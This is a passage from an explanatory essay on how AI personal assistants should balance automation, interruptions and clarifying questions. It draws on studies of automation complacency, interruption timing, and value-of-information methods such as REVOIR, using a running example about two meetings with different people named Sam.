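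Jamieson and Skraaning also have evidence from two other studies. Their presentation includes an earlier study on a French simulator, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance in a failure. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and could ignore the automated procedures, so the lack of an effect is hard to interpret. In the other study, from 2009, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track, and flagged 17 as probable. After experts analyzed these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

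In another nuclear study, the engineer Qing Tao did find part of the trade-off when comparing paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for a nuclear plant. With more automation, operators performed well and had less mental work, but their situation awareness fell.

Given these studies, we can't assume that more automation always harms trained professionals. But the studies don't show that it is harmless, especially when the automation is wrong. They also offer limited reassurance about users of personal assistants, who don't have a nuclear crew's procedures, colleagues or training.

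### Complacency and bias

An operator who can catch an error may still not look for it. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They proposed an attention-based explanation for both complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually studied separately.

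Checking an assistant's work less is often sensible, although the word "complacency" makes it sound like a character flaw. Suppose an assistant makes one mistake in every 200 calendar changes, and checking a change takes half a minute. The user would spend 100 minutes to find one error. That time is well spent if the error would lose Novak's contract, but not if it would only misplace a catch-up with Patel. Users become complacent when they give both kinds of change the same quick glance.

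Reliability makes the problem worse. Bainbridge noted that operators won't monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A user will keep checking an assistant that makes a mistake every week. If it makes only one a year, the user will probably have stopped checking by the time it happens, and may have given the assistant more important work.

Automation bias is the tendency to treat a decision aid's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't point it out, as when a user overlooks Novak's request because the assistant filed it under newsletters. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the user approves moving the wrong Sam's meeting.

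These errors need different remedies. Users could prevent errors of commission by reading approval prompts more carefully, but approval fatigue, the decline in attention as prompts pile up, makes such errors more likely. To catch a misfiled message, users would have to look at least occasionally through mail that the assistant has classed as unimportant, which is the work they wanted to avoid.

One possible remedy is to let people experience a failure during training, so that they learn early that the system can be wrong. Earlier research found that this affects how people work with automation, but none of the 18 pooled experiments included such training. A new assistant could show its user a few realistic mistakes, clearly labeled as examples, but it shouldn't make real ones on purpose to keep the user alert. Bainbridge considered artificially raising a computer's failure rate and rejected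 the idea because operators would stop trusting the system.

### From the control room to the calendar

Pilots and plant operators monitor automation as part of their job, but people get an assistant so that they don't have to. An assistant's user probably never watches it for half an hour, so the half-hour limit on vigilance matters little here. Complacency matters more, because it appears when other tasks compete for attention, and the user is nearly always doing something else.

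A second difference is that the user of an assistant usually has more time to fix a problem. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. A reactor operator may have seconds to respond to a fault, but a user who learns on Monday that the assistant has moved the wrong meeting has until Wednesday to sort it out and can think about what to write to Novak. Some of an assistant's tasks are more urgent, such as rebooking a missed flight or stopping a payment, and the older findings on sudden takeovers are more relevant to those.

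The kind of failure differs too, because performance "after a breakdown" in the meta-analysis meant performance once the automation had stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. If a calendar assistant goes offline, its user can move the meeting themselves. An assistant that keeps working but makes mistakes is more dangerous. Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but a meeting moved by mistake looks just like one moved correctly. The meta-analysis covered this sort of error under situation awareness, counting cases in which people followed bad advice or missed a problem that the system hadn't reported. That row of the table is more relevant to an assistant's user than the row on breakdowns, though its results were also more mixed.

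Users have an advantage over operators in checking some decisions, because they know what they meant without being trained. If the assistant reports, "I moved Wednesday's contract meeting with Sam Novak," a user who meant Sam Patel can see the mistake immediately. Users lose this advantage when the task is to find the best of four hundred flights or the one urgent message among a thousand. They then face the impossible task Bainbridge described, because they can say whether the chosen flight looks acceptable but can't tell whether a better one was available without repeating the search.

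The effect on skill is harder to determine. Moving a calendar entry takes little practice, and forgetting how would do little harm. But people learn to write to an unhappy client, or to judge which of fifty messages can't wait, by doing it and seeing how others react. Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators applies here. Someone who has dealt with clients for ten years can tell when an assistant's draft is too blunt, but a new employee who has always sent the assistant's drafts may not be able to. The experiments on degrees of automation don't test this directly, because they didn't follow people over years of delegated work.

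Users probably lose awareness of their own affairs sooner than they lose skill. People who arrange their own week know roughly what is in it, and they know, for example, that Thursday is a bad day because the school closes early. If an assistant arranges the week, the user has to learn all this by reading, and the assistant may not know about the school. A daily summary would help, though perhaps less than expected. Bainbridge cited research suggesting that people remember information better the more they have had to think about its meaning. She wondered whether operators would learn much from displays so clear that they required no thought. Users may likewise learn little from a neat list of tomorrow's meetings.

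Asking the user to choose between two times for Novak's meeting might therefore raise their awareness more than telling them the assistant has picked one. But answering a question takes more effort than reading a report, and the question usually arrives while the user is busy with something else.

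## What does an interruption cost, and when does it cost least?

A user is halfway through a paragraph of a report when her assistant asks, "Patel or Novak?" Typing the answer takes two seconds, but the question disrupts her work for longer. The alert can distract her even if she doesn't open it. To answer, she has to stop writing and remember what she asked the assistant to do. Then she has to find her place in the report and recall what she was about to write. Afterwards she may make a mistake she would otherwise have avoided, or feel more harried.

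A designer can make an interruption less disruptive without changing when the question arrives. If the assistant asks a user whether she means Tuesday's catch-up with Sam Patel or Wednesday's contract meeting with Sam Novak, she can answer without opening her calendar. Better wording won't help her find her place again in the report she was working on, though.

The worst effect of an interruption can be that people lose their place in what they were doing. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, describes an accident in Detroit in which an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew during their preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about possible windshear. The message was short and useful, and the crew dealt with it, but they never went back to the checklist. As a result, they took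 off with the wing flaps in the wrong position, and the plane crashed.

### Faster work and more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them students at German universities, to play a human resources manager answering email after a holiday. Each participant answered three sets of twelve messages, one without interruptions and two while a "supervisor" phoned or sent instant messages about every two minutes. The supervisor's questions were about human resources in one of the interrupted sets and about unrelated matters in the other, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a company party.

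| Average result | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the email, excluding interruptions | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Errors | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Words per message | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Stress, on a 20-point scale | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Time pressure | 11.0 | 12.7 | 12.2 |
| Effort | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

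In a study by Mark and colleagues, people finished an email task about ten per cent sooner when a supervisor kept interrupting them, and they made no more errors. They also reported more stress, frustration and effort. The researchers suggest that people speed up to compensate for the time they expect to lose.

The gain in speed is smaller than it looks. In the set with questions on the same topic, working time fell by about 11 per cent, but the messages were also about 7 per cent shorter. The experimenters also subtracted the time spent on the interruptions, so the participants didn't necessarily finish the whole session sooner. Each set lasted only about twenty minutes, so the experiment can't show whether people would get used to the interruptions over a working day or become increasingly strained. Still, a developer who measured only how fast users finish their work would miss most of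 the harm interruptions do.

The evidence on speed and stress also conflicts. Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, reports the reverse pattern, with longer task times but no effect on stress, pressure or flow. Differences between tasks may explain some of the conflict. McFarlane cites research by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions improved performance in some kinds of work but harmed it on complex tasks. Answering simple emails from a fact sheet is probably closer to the first kind, and writing a difficult report to the second.

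### What the 23 minutes measured

People often say that it takes about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The figure appears in a Gallup interview with Gloria Mark, the first author of the email experiment. Her team had followed 36 office workers for three days and timed their activities to the second. The number of workers matches that in *Managing currents of work* (González and Mark, 2005), which studied people at two companies. Mark said that people returned to 82 per cent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, but usually did about two other tasks first.

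So the figure measures how long people stayed away from a task, and they spent much of that time doing other work. It doesn't measure how long they needed to regain their concentration once they returned.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) reports a similar measurement for 24 workers at one company, who took an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds to return to an interrupted task and did a little over two other pieces of work in between. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average. Since no absence can be shorter than zero minutes, a spread that wide means that some very long absences pulled up the average, and most people probably came back much sooner. In both sets of observations, workers caused roughly half of the interruptions themselves by switching tasks without any outside prompt.

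We therefore can't use the 23-minute figure to estimate how long one question from an assistant will delay the user. She might say which Sam she meant and be back at her report within ten seconds, or she might open her mailbox to check, find six new messages and return an hour later.

The office workers did describe trouble picking up where they had left off. One said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again. They objected most to interruptions that forced them to think about a different project, and found interruptions about their current work helpful. In the email experiment, however, questions on the same topic caused as much stress as unrelated ones. A question about Novak may feel more welcome while the user is reading Novak's contract, but it may be just as stressful.

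### Interrupting between steps

How disruptive a question is also depends on when it arrives during a task. Bailey and Konstan (2006) reasoned that the best moment to interrupt should be between two tasks, when a person has freed the mental resources used for one and not yet committed them to the next. But any task contains smaller steps, so a designer has to decide which boundaries between steps are also suitable for a question.

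In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey showed 25 people recordings of someone working at a computer and asked them to note where each step began. They predicted that an interruption would do the least harm at a boundary that most viewers had noted, and the most harm in the middle of a step on which viewers disagreed.

They then tested the prediction on 16 students, who corrected documents, summarized video clips and searched the web for publications. In three of the four conditions, a news story filled the screen during the task, and the student had to choose a headline for it before continuing. The story appeared at a predicted good moment, such as just after a correction, at a predicted bad moment, such as during a correction, or at a random moment. In the fourth condition, no story appeared.

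Annoyance was 56 per cent higher at the bad moments than at the good ones, frustration 49 per cent higher and time pressure 55 per cent higher. Students also rated the program as 43 per cent more respectful of their work when it interrupted at a good moment. (The paper's introduction instead reports annoyance as 56 per cent lower at the good moments. That would be a larger effect, since a 56 per cent rise corresponds to only a 36 per cent fall.) Timing had no measurable effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly students returned to them, though the software recorded these times only to the second.

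For a designer, the comparison with random moments matters more, because a program that ignores what its user is doing interrupts more or less at random. The evidence for this comparison is weaker. Good moments were reliably better than random ones only on time pressure, though the experiment was small and may have missed other differences. Some of the bad moments were also unusually bad, because the news story covered the video clip and several students turned down the narration so that they could read.

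Another good time to ask, which the experiment didn't include, is right after the user makes a request. When she has just typed "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday," she is still thinking about the meeting and looking at the assistant, so she can answer "Sam Patel or Sam Novak?" with hardly any shift of attention. If the assistant searches her mail for ten minutes and has to ask anyway, she will have gone back to her report, and the question will interrupt her.

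### Four ways to deliver a question

Often the assistant discovers its question later, when the user is already busy. McFarlane distinguishes four methods of delivering an interruption.

| Method | What happens when the assistant has a question |
|---|---|
| Immediate | The question appears at once, and the user has to deal with it |
| Negotiated | A signal tells the user that a question is waiting, and she decides when to open it |
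| Mediated | A program judges when the user can be interrupted and holds the question until then |
| Scheduled | The question waits for a time agreed in advance, such as noon |

He compared them using a computer game that players couldn't pause. Diplomats jumped from an overrun embassy, and the player moved stretcher-bearers to bounce each one three times, at three different places, towards safety. During each round of four and a half minutes, 80 small shape- or colour-matching puzzles also arrived. A puzzle hid the whole game while the diplomats kept falling.

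In the immediate version, each puzzle appeared as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, the puzzle flashed on the screen for 150 milliseconds, and the player opened it when ready. In the mediated version, a program counted the diplomats on the screen and generally held the puzzles until there were few. The scheduled version delivered the waiting puzzles every 25 seconds. Thirty-six people played all four versions and also did the game and the puzzles separately.

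*Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, McFarlane's 1998 dissertation, describes an experiment with 36 people. Negotiation was the best method overall, but immediate delivery was better where even small delays in handling the puzzles mattered. McFarlane found mixed support for his more specific predictions and concluded that each method involves trade-offs.

McFarlane designed the game to resemble jobs such as air traffic control and emergency dispatch, in which events continue while the operator looks away. A report stays as it is when its writer stops typing, so an immediate question probably does less harm in an office than in the game. Negotiation also takes effort, because the user has to notice the signal and remember that something is waiting. McFarlane cites a study by Katz in which people sometimes preferred an immediate interruption because negotiating wasn't worth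 the effort. This preference seems likely when a question takes two seconds to answer.

Mediation spares the user that effort if the mediator judges well. But McFarlane notes that delegating the problem creates a new task, supervising the mediator. A user who suspects her assistant is holding back important questions may interrupt her own work to check for them.

### Holding a message, up to a limit

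A mediator that always waits for a better moment may wait too long. McFarlane's program avoided this by limiting the queue. When more than six puzzles were waiting, it interrupted even a player with four or more diplomats on the screen. Bounded deferral, which Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied in 2005, limits the waiting time instead. The system holds a message while the user is busy and delivers it when she becomes available or the time limit runs out, whichever comes first.

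Suppose Novak writes at nine to ask whether she can come on Thursday instead, and she needs an answer by noon. The user is in a meeting until half past ten. The assistant could hold the question until the meeting ends, but ask by half past eleven even if the meeting is still going. Bounded deferral and delayed action both use a timer, but when a deferral's timer runs out, the assistant asks the user instead of rescheduling Novak's visit.

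The limit should depend mainly on when the answer stops being useful. Adamczyk and Bailey proposed that each urgent notice have its own deadline, and that the system look for a good moment before then and use the least intrusive signal that will get the user's attention. A very short limit would leave little chance of finding a better moment. Mark and colleagues found that the office workers they observed spent an average of about 11 minutes on one piece of work before they switched to another or were interrupted. A 15-minute limit would therefore often include a change of task, though the length of these stretches varied widely.

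If several programs wait for the same break, the user may get all their messages at once. Something similar happens in open offices. Mark told Gallup that workers listen for a colleague to reach a stopping point, and then "everyone rushes over and interrupts". A single assistant that handles all of a user's notifications could put them in order or combine them, but separate apps that don't share information can't.

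Batching delivers all the notices from a period together at a scheduled time. Stress research suggests this may help. McFarlane cites a review by Cohen, who found that unpredictable and uncontrollable interruptions cause stress that can harm people's performance afterwards. A list that arrives every day at five is predictable, and if the user chose the time, she also controls it.

Batching works well for reports that need no reply, such as a list of files the assistant has renamed, but less well for questions. If the assistant delivers a batch every three hours, a question that comes up at a random time waits ninety minutes on average, and so does the task that depends on it. Some reports shouldn't wait either, such as one that Novak's meeting has moved, because the user may need to reverse the change quickly.

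### When people disagree about the right moment

An assistant that offers unrequested information can choose its timing more freely than one that needs an answer, but it also has to judge when the information will be welcome. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this using 35 group chats in which 89 people, in groups of two to four, discussed research questions or planned a trip or event. Afterwards, the participants wrote factual messages that an AI agent could usefully have contributed, such as a bus fare. Members of the group then marked the best point in the transcript for each message and the range in which it would have been acceptable, or rejected the message.

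The resulting benchmark, PITCH, contains 384 messages and 1,091 judgments. All the participants who judged a message agreed on the best point for only 30 per cent of messages, but for 77 per cent there was at least one point they all accepted. After seeing one another's choices, participants kept the same best point in 85 per cent of the judgments they revisited. Some messages had more than one natural place. One group could have used a suggestion about snacks both when food first came up and much later, when the conversation returned to it.

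These results suggest that it may be fairly easy to avoid annoying people but is likely to be hard to find the perfect moment to interrupt them. They don't show how often an agent should keep quiet. Participants rejected a message in only 44 of the judgments, but they had written the messages to be helpful, and an agent's own ideas might be much less welcome.

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 AI models in 28 configurations. When the models could read the whole transcript, they placed 93 per cent of the messages at a point that at least one participant accepted. When they saw the conversation one turn at a time, as an assistant in a live chat would, the figure fell to 51 per cent. They placed 46 per cent too early for everyone and only 1 per cent too late. Letting them see five turns ahead helped only slightly.

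A model can easily speak too early in such a test, because it decides after every turn whether to deliver the message, and its first yes is final. If the right moment comes after 25 turns, and the model has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly answering yes at each earlier turn, it has about an even chance of speaking too soon. An assistant that watches a conversation all day faces the same problem.

Another cause seems to be that the tested models treated relevance as a sufficient reason to interrupt. Wang and colleagues used a separate AI model to classify the justifications that the tested models gave for speaking. About 93 per cent of the justifications were based only on the message's relevance at that point, and 0.14 per cent addressed whether to wait.

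People who hadn't taken part in the conversations also did poorly when they had to decide live. They placed 54 per cent of the messages acceptably and 40 per cent too early. They made only 192 placements, so chance could explain their small advantage over the average model. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched at least one participant's best point for 33 per cent of the messages, compared with 24 per cent for the outsiders. The comparison is a little unfair to the models and the outsiders, because the participants already knew how the conversation would continue when they chose their points.

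Timing matters less if the user can easily ignore the message. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (Zhang, Davis and colleagues, 2026), 16 people used a text editor in which AI "partners" placed suggestions in a side panel. The writers could decide what each partner did and when it might offer help. Over a week, they often ignored the suggestions to keep their flow, and they found them less intrusive when the visual signal was small and the wording didn't tell them what to do. The study relied on diaries and interviews, so it can't show how much attention the ignored suggestions took. Easily ignored messages also don't suit clarifying questions, which need an answer.

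### Can an assistant tell when its user is available?

Microsoft advises designers of AI systems to time interruptions "based on the user's current task and environment". A calendar gives an assistant only a rough guide to both. The user may be free to answer during a meeting in which she has nothing to say, and busy writing during an hour that her calendar shows as empty.

Typing and mouse movements provide more detail, but they are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pause in writing can mean that the writer is concentrating, stuck or rereading. A writer who is stuck might welcome a message that she would resent while concentrating.

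The experiment on good and bad moments didn't solve this problem, because an experimenter did the inferring by watching each student's screen from another computer and sending the news story when the student reached the right step. The results indicate what good timing is worth, but they don't show that software can achieve it. A year later, Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, observed that existing systems for timing interruptions lacked the necessary information about users' tasks. A current model could probably recognize from the screen that a user has just finished a paragraph, but it would have to see everything else on the screen too, including messages from people who never agreed to let the assistant read them.

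Physical tasks require more monitoring. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that runs on augmented-reality glasses and guides people through tasks such as making tea. The assistant uses a camera and motion sensors to follow the wearer's head and hands, because a large head movement often means that their attention is shifting. Its timing was up to 2.29 times as accurate as that of the comparison systems, and 90 per cent of the 20 people in a user study found it useful. The ratio doesn't show how often the timing was right, however. The system also relied on the known order of steps in making tea to work out what the wearer was doing, and tasks such as writing a report have no such order.

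Even good information about availability may not reduce the number of interruptions. In the study of 24 office workers, colleagues in neighbouring cubicles could hear when someone was busy and often waited. People who sat next to a teammate worked for about twelve minutes before switching, compared with ten for those who sat apart. But 63 per cent of their stretches of work ended in an interruption, compared with 49 per cent for the others. Knowing that someone is free can encourage people to interrupt, and an assistant that detects every moment its user is free might interrupt too often.

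Mark wrote that people give up privacy when technology shows whether they are interruptible, and suggested limiting how much detail it gives to others. A program on the user's own computer could do this by sharing only "free" or "busy" and not what is on the screen. The user can also set a status by hand, which requires no monitoring, though she will sometimes forget to change it. For a question that takes two seconds to answer, a calendar and the fact that she has just written to the assistant may be enough, and slightly better timing would not justify recording her screen all day.

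## How can an assistant calculate whether to act or ask?

Even a two-second question wastes the user's attention if the assistant is almost certainly right, but a question that takes her ten minutes may be worth asking if a mistake could lose a client. In 1999, Horvitz used his scheduling system LookOut to show how software could weigh the interruption against the likelihood and consequences of a mistake.

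LookOut worked inside Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or make an appointment. The classifier had been trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on this probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for her to correct and save. If she ignored a question, it disappeared after a while.

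LookOut could also do part of the job. If it couldn't work out which day an email meant, it showed the most likely week and let the user choose the day. Horvitz recommended this approach because a partial but correct action leaves the user with less to undo than a precise wrong guess.

### The probability at which acting pays

Horvitz's calculation starts with four outcomes. The user either wants the service or doesn't, and the system either acts or does nothing. Each outcome has a utility, a number between 0 and 1 for how good it is for the user. If p is the probability that she wants the service, then

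expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The two are equal at a threshold that Horvitz calls p*. Solving for it gives

p* = H ÷ (H + B)

where H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted), and B is the benefit of acting when she does, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted). The system should act if p is above p*.

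The utilities below are invented to show how the calculation works. The middle row is for a question such as "Shall I make an appointment?"

| What LookOut does | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the calendar | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

If we leave out the middle row for now, H is 0.4 and B is 0.6, so p* is 0.4. LookOut should therefore open the calendar whenever the probability that the user wants it is above 0.4, even if she probably doesn't, because failing to help would be worse than opening a window she has to close. If she is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, and lowering its utility from 0.5 to 0 raises p* to 0.6. If she is in a hurry, missing help is worse, and lowering that utility from 0.4 to 0.1 reduces p* to about 0.31.

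Asking is a third option with its own expected utility. It is usually a little worse than acting when the user wants the service, and much better than acting when she doesn't. With the numbers in the table, asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 17 per cent, and acting is better than asking once p exceeds 75 per cent, so LookOut should ask when p is between the two. If asking were worth only 0.6 whether or not she wanted an appointment, LookOut should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing would be better at every value of p.

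### Two Sams, in minutes

A user who says "Move my meeting with Sam to Thursday" clearly wants something done, so the assistant is unsure only about which meeting she means. Suppose that moving the right one is worth 10 minutes of her time and moving the wrong one costs her L minutes. A question costs c minutes, and she always answers it correctly. If e is the probability that the assistant has picked the wrong Sam, then

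value of acting = (1 − e) × 10 − e × L = 10 − e × (10 + L)

value of asking = 10 − c

Acting is therefore better when

e < c ÷ (10 + L)

The sum 10 + L appears because a wrong move does damage and also leaves the original job undone. The table shows how sure the assistant must be before acting without asking.

| Cost of the question | Private calendar entry (L = 2) | Client has been notified (L = 60) |
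|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Over 91.7% | Over 98.6% |
| 5 minutes | Over 58.3% | Over 92.9% |

A question might take up one minute of the user's time if she has just typed the request, and five if she has gone back to writing a report. Both figures are only illustrations, because the time lost to an interruption varies so much.

The confidence an assistant needs also depends on which meeting it is about to move. Wrongly moving Sam Patel's catch-up is little worse than wrongly changing a private entry, but wrongly moving Sam Novak's contract meeting means writing to a client to apologize. If asking takes one minute, an assistant that is 95 per cent sure the user means Patel should go ahead, but one that is 95 per cent sure she means Novak should ask.

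If asking takes five minutes, then by the same calculation the assistant should move Novak's meeting despite a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, because the expected loss is only 0.05 × 70, or 3.5 minutes. Many users would be uneasy about that, and one good reason is that the calculation includes only the user's time. If the mistake would also waste an hour of Novak's time, L is 130 and the expected loss is 6.5 minutes, so the assistant should ask.

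Doing nothing has a value of zero in this example. Asking is worse than doing nothing if the question takes more than ten minutes of the user's time, because the move is worth only ten. In that case, the assistant should move Novak's meeting if it is over 85.7 per cent sure and otherwise leave it alone. But the assistant can often reduce the time a question takes by waiting. If the user will be free in half an hour, a question that takes five minutes of their time now may take only one then, and waiting makes sense as long as the delay itself does less than four minutes' worth of harm.

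### What an answer is worth

The benefit of an answer, before subtracting the cost of getting it, is called the value of information. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question to the user as the difference between two quantities:

value of information = expected value of the best decision after the answer − value of the best decision now

Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure which Sam the user means. If a client will hear about the change, acting now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 70, or 3 minutes, and acting after a correct answer is worth 10, so the answer is worth 7 minutes. For a private entry, acting now is worth 8.8 minutes, so the answer adds only 1.2. A one-minute question is worth asking in either case, but a five-minute question is worth asking only if a client will hear about the change.

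An answer has value only if it could change what the assistant does, however much uncertainty it removes. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, and the answer to a yes-or-no question removes at most one on average. If the assistant is 90 per cent sure which of two Sams the user means, asking would remove an average of 0.47 bits. Suppose the assistant also doesn't know how the user arranged the meeting, and thinks phone and email are equally likely. Asking about that would remove a full bit, but the answer would be worth nothing because the assistant would move the same meeting either way.

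More uncertainty doesn't always make an answer more valuable, either. When the assistant is only 80 per cent sure about the client meeting, acting has a negative expected value, so its best option without an answer is to do nothing. The answer is then worth the full 10 minutes. The answer is still worth 10 minutes at 60 per cent, because doing nothing is still the best alternative.

Many systems ask questions until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. Dong and colleagues compared this approach with one based on the value of information. They had language models list what a user might want, assign each possibility a probability, predict the answers to possible questions and estimate how much each question would improve the final choice. In one test, a model had to guess an animal from 100 candidates or diagnose a patient from 15 diseases, and a correct diagnosis counted ten times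 as much as a correct animal guess. When each question lowered the score by 0.01 points, the value-of-information method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49.

Dong and colleagues also tested flight recommendations and shopping requests from which they had removed details such as size or colour. Their method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across different tasks and penalties for asking a question. They describe it as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold for each task. But the researchers had to supply the value of a correct diagnosis and the penalty for asking a question, and an assistant managing someone's calendar isn't given those numbers.

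Reducing uncertainty can still be a useful goal for training. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write clarifying questions for agents doing simulated retail and airline tasks. The model earned a reward when the user's reply made the true goal more probable in the model's estimate. Without any questions, the agents succeeded on 15.4 per cent of tasks. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agents succeeded slightly less often. After training, it asked 1.3, and they succeeded on 17.8 per cent. However, the reward depends on how hard a detail is to guess, not on whether a wrong guess would waste a few seconds or lead to a cancelled flight.

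### Simulating the answer before asking

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, published a method in September called REVOIR. It adds an option that the calculation about the two Sams left out, which is to act and let the user correct a mistake. Applied to the request about Sam, it would work like this:

1. A language model lists what the user might mean, such as Patel's catch-up, Novak's contract meeting or both. It scores each possibility from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation and turns the scores into probabilities.
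2. The model drafts several questions. For each one, it predicts how the user would reply under each possible meaning, updates the probabilities, and estimates how well it could then do the task. It averages these estimates and subtracts the cost to the user of reading the question and answering it.
3. It estimates the value of acting immediately. If the user can object afterwards, it also simulates her correction and a second attempt.
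4. It asks the best question if that has the higher value, and otherwise acts. When the user replies, it starts again from the first step.

The third step can change the decision. Suppose the assistant moves a private entry and tells the user, who takes half a minute to read the report. If the move was wrong, the user spends another three minutes getting the right meeting moved. Acting is then worth 9.5 − 3e minutes, where e is the chance that the move is wrong, and asking a one-minute question is worth 9, so the assistant should act if it is over 83.3 per cent sure. If a question takes five minutes, acting is better even when the assistant is only 50 per cent sure. A correction helps much less with Novak's meeting, because Novak has already received the notice by then. The calculation also assumes that the user reads the report while there is still time to correct the mistake.

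Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this with ambiguous factual questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. They varied how many words a simulated user would read and write before the messages counted as a burden. With a small Llama model, REVOIR asked roughly half as many questions when the user could correct it. The total number of questions and corrections also fell at six of the seven word limits, but rose from 1.94 to 2.24 at the lowest.

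Another version of REVOIR asks questions to reduce uncertainty instead of to improve the answer. When users couldn't make corrections, it asked up to nine questions, compared with fewer than six for the original, and its best score for correctness was slightly lower (0.54 against 0.55). Calculating the value of information here mainly reduced the number of questions and hardly improved the answers.

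The second test, ADAPT, gives an agent cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen, such as making an omelette for someone who wants non-dairy milk but hasn't said so. The table shows results for simulated users whose preferences the trained models and REVOIR had not seen.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning agent | 36.8% | 2.4 |
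| Model fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users' preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Agent told the user's preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples in its prompt, REVOIR beat the fine-tuned model by 13 percentage points and the always-ask agent by 5, while asking far fewer questions than either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report a higher score, 58.8 per cent, for users REVOIR had seen before, but this is less impressive because the examples included those users' actual preferences. The version without examples provides the fairest comparison with the always-ask agent, and it did about equally well while asking a tenth as many questions.

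The ordinary reasoning agent asked about as many questions as REVOIR but satisfied far fewer preferences, so REVOIR's advantage over it can't come from asking more often. REVOIR may have asked better questions or made better use of the answers.

The formula also wasn't enough by itself. The results in the table come from a version that estimates the probability of each preference separately. Another version, which considered complete sets of preferences, satisfied only 33.0 per cent of preferences without examples, less than the ordinary agent. An assistant that starts with a poor list of what the user might want will calculate the value of the wrong questions.

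REVOIR may also have stopped asking too early. In ADAPT, each question subtracted only 0.0005 from a score on which satisfying every preference was worth 1, so stopping after about two questions means REVOIR estimated almost no benefit from a third. Yet it still did much worse than the agent that knew the preferences. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a second.

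Extra reasoning didn't replace this kind of calculation. The ordinary agents in the factual test reasoned in text before deciding what to do, but had no explicit estimate of what an answer was worth. They generally asked fewer questions when the researchers raised the reasoning effort. With GPT-5.4-mini, they asked very few questions at any setting above "low", and their answers didn't steadily improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models spent the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether they needed to ask.

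Not asking was sometimes the better strategy in that test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from every version of the film and beat all the methods that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalize long answers. An assistant can answer for every possible meaning when the user wants information, but it can't sensibly move both Sams' meetings to be safe.

REVOIR also uses more tokens (pieces of text). With the small Llama model and the lowest word limit, it used about 10,600 per conversation, compared with 2,600 for the ordinary agent. Language models also played the users in both tests. In a small check, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but real users may not answer as predictably.

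### How people make the same choice

People seem to consider both uncertainty and cost when they decide whether to ask, though not quite as the formula recommends. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to imagine situations such as tending a bar when a customer says, "What drinks do you have?" They could list every drink, list only one kind, or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had either two or four drinks of each kind, and customers either almost always wanted the same kind or were equally likely to want either.

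When the list was long, participants asked more often if they were unsure what the customer wanted. When it was short, uncertainty made them more likely to list everything but had no clear effect on how often they asked. A bartender with four drinks can name them all faster than he can ask a question and wait for the reply.

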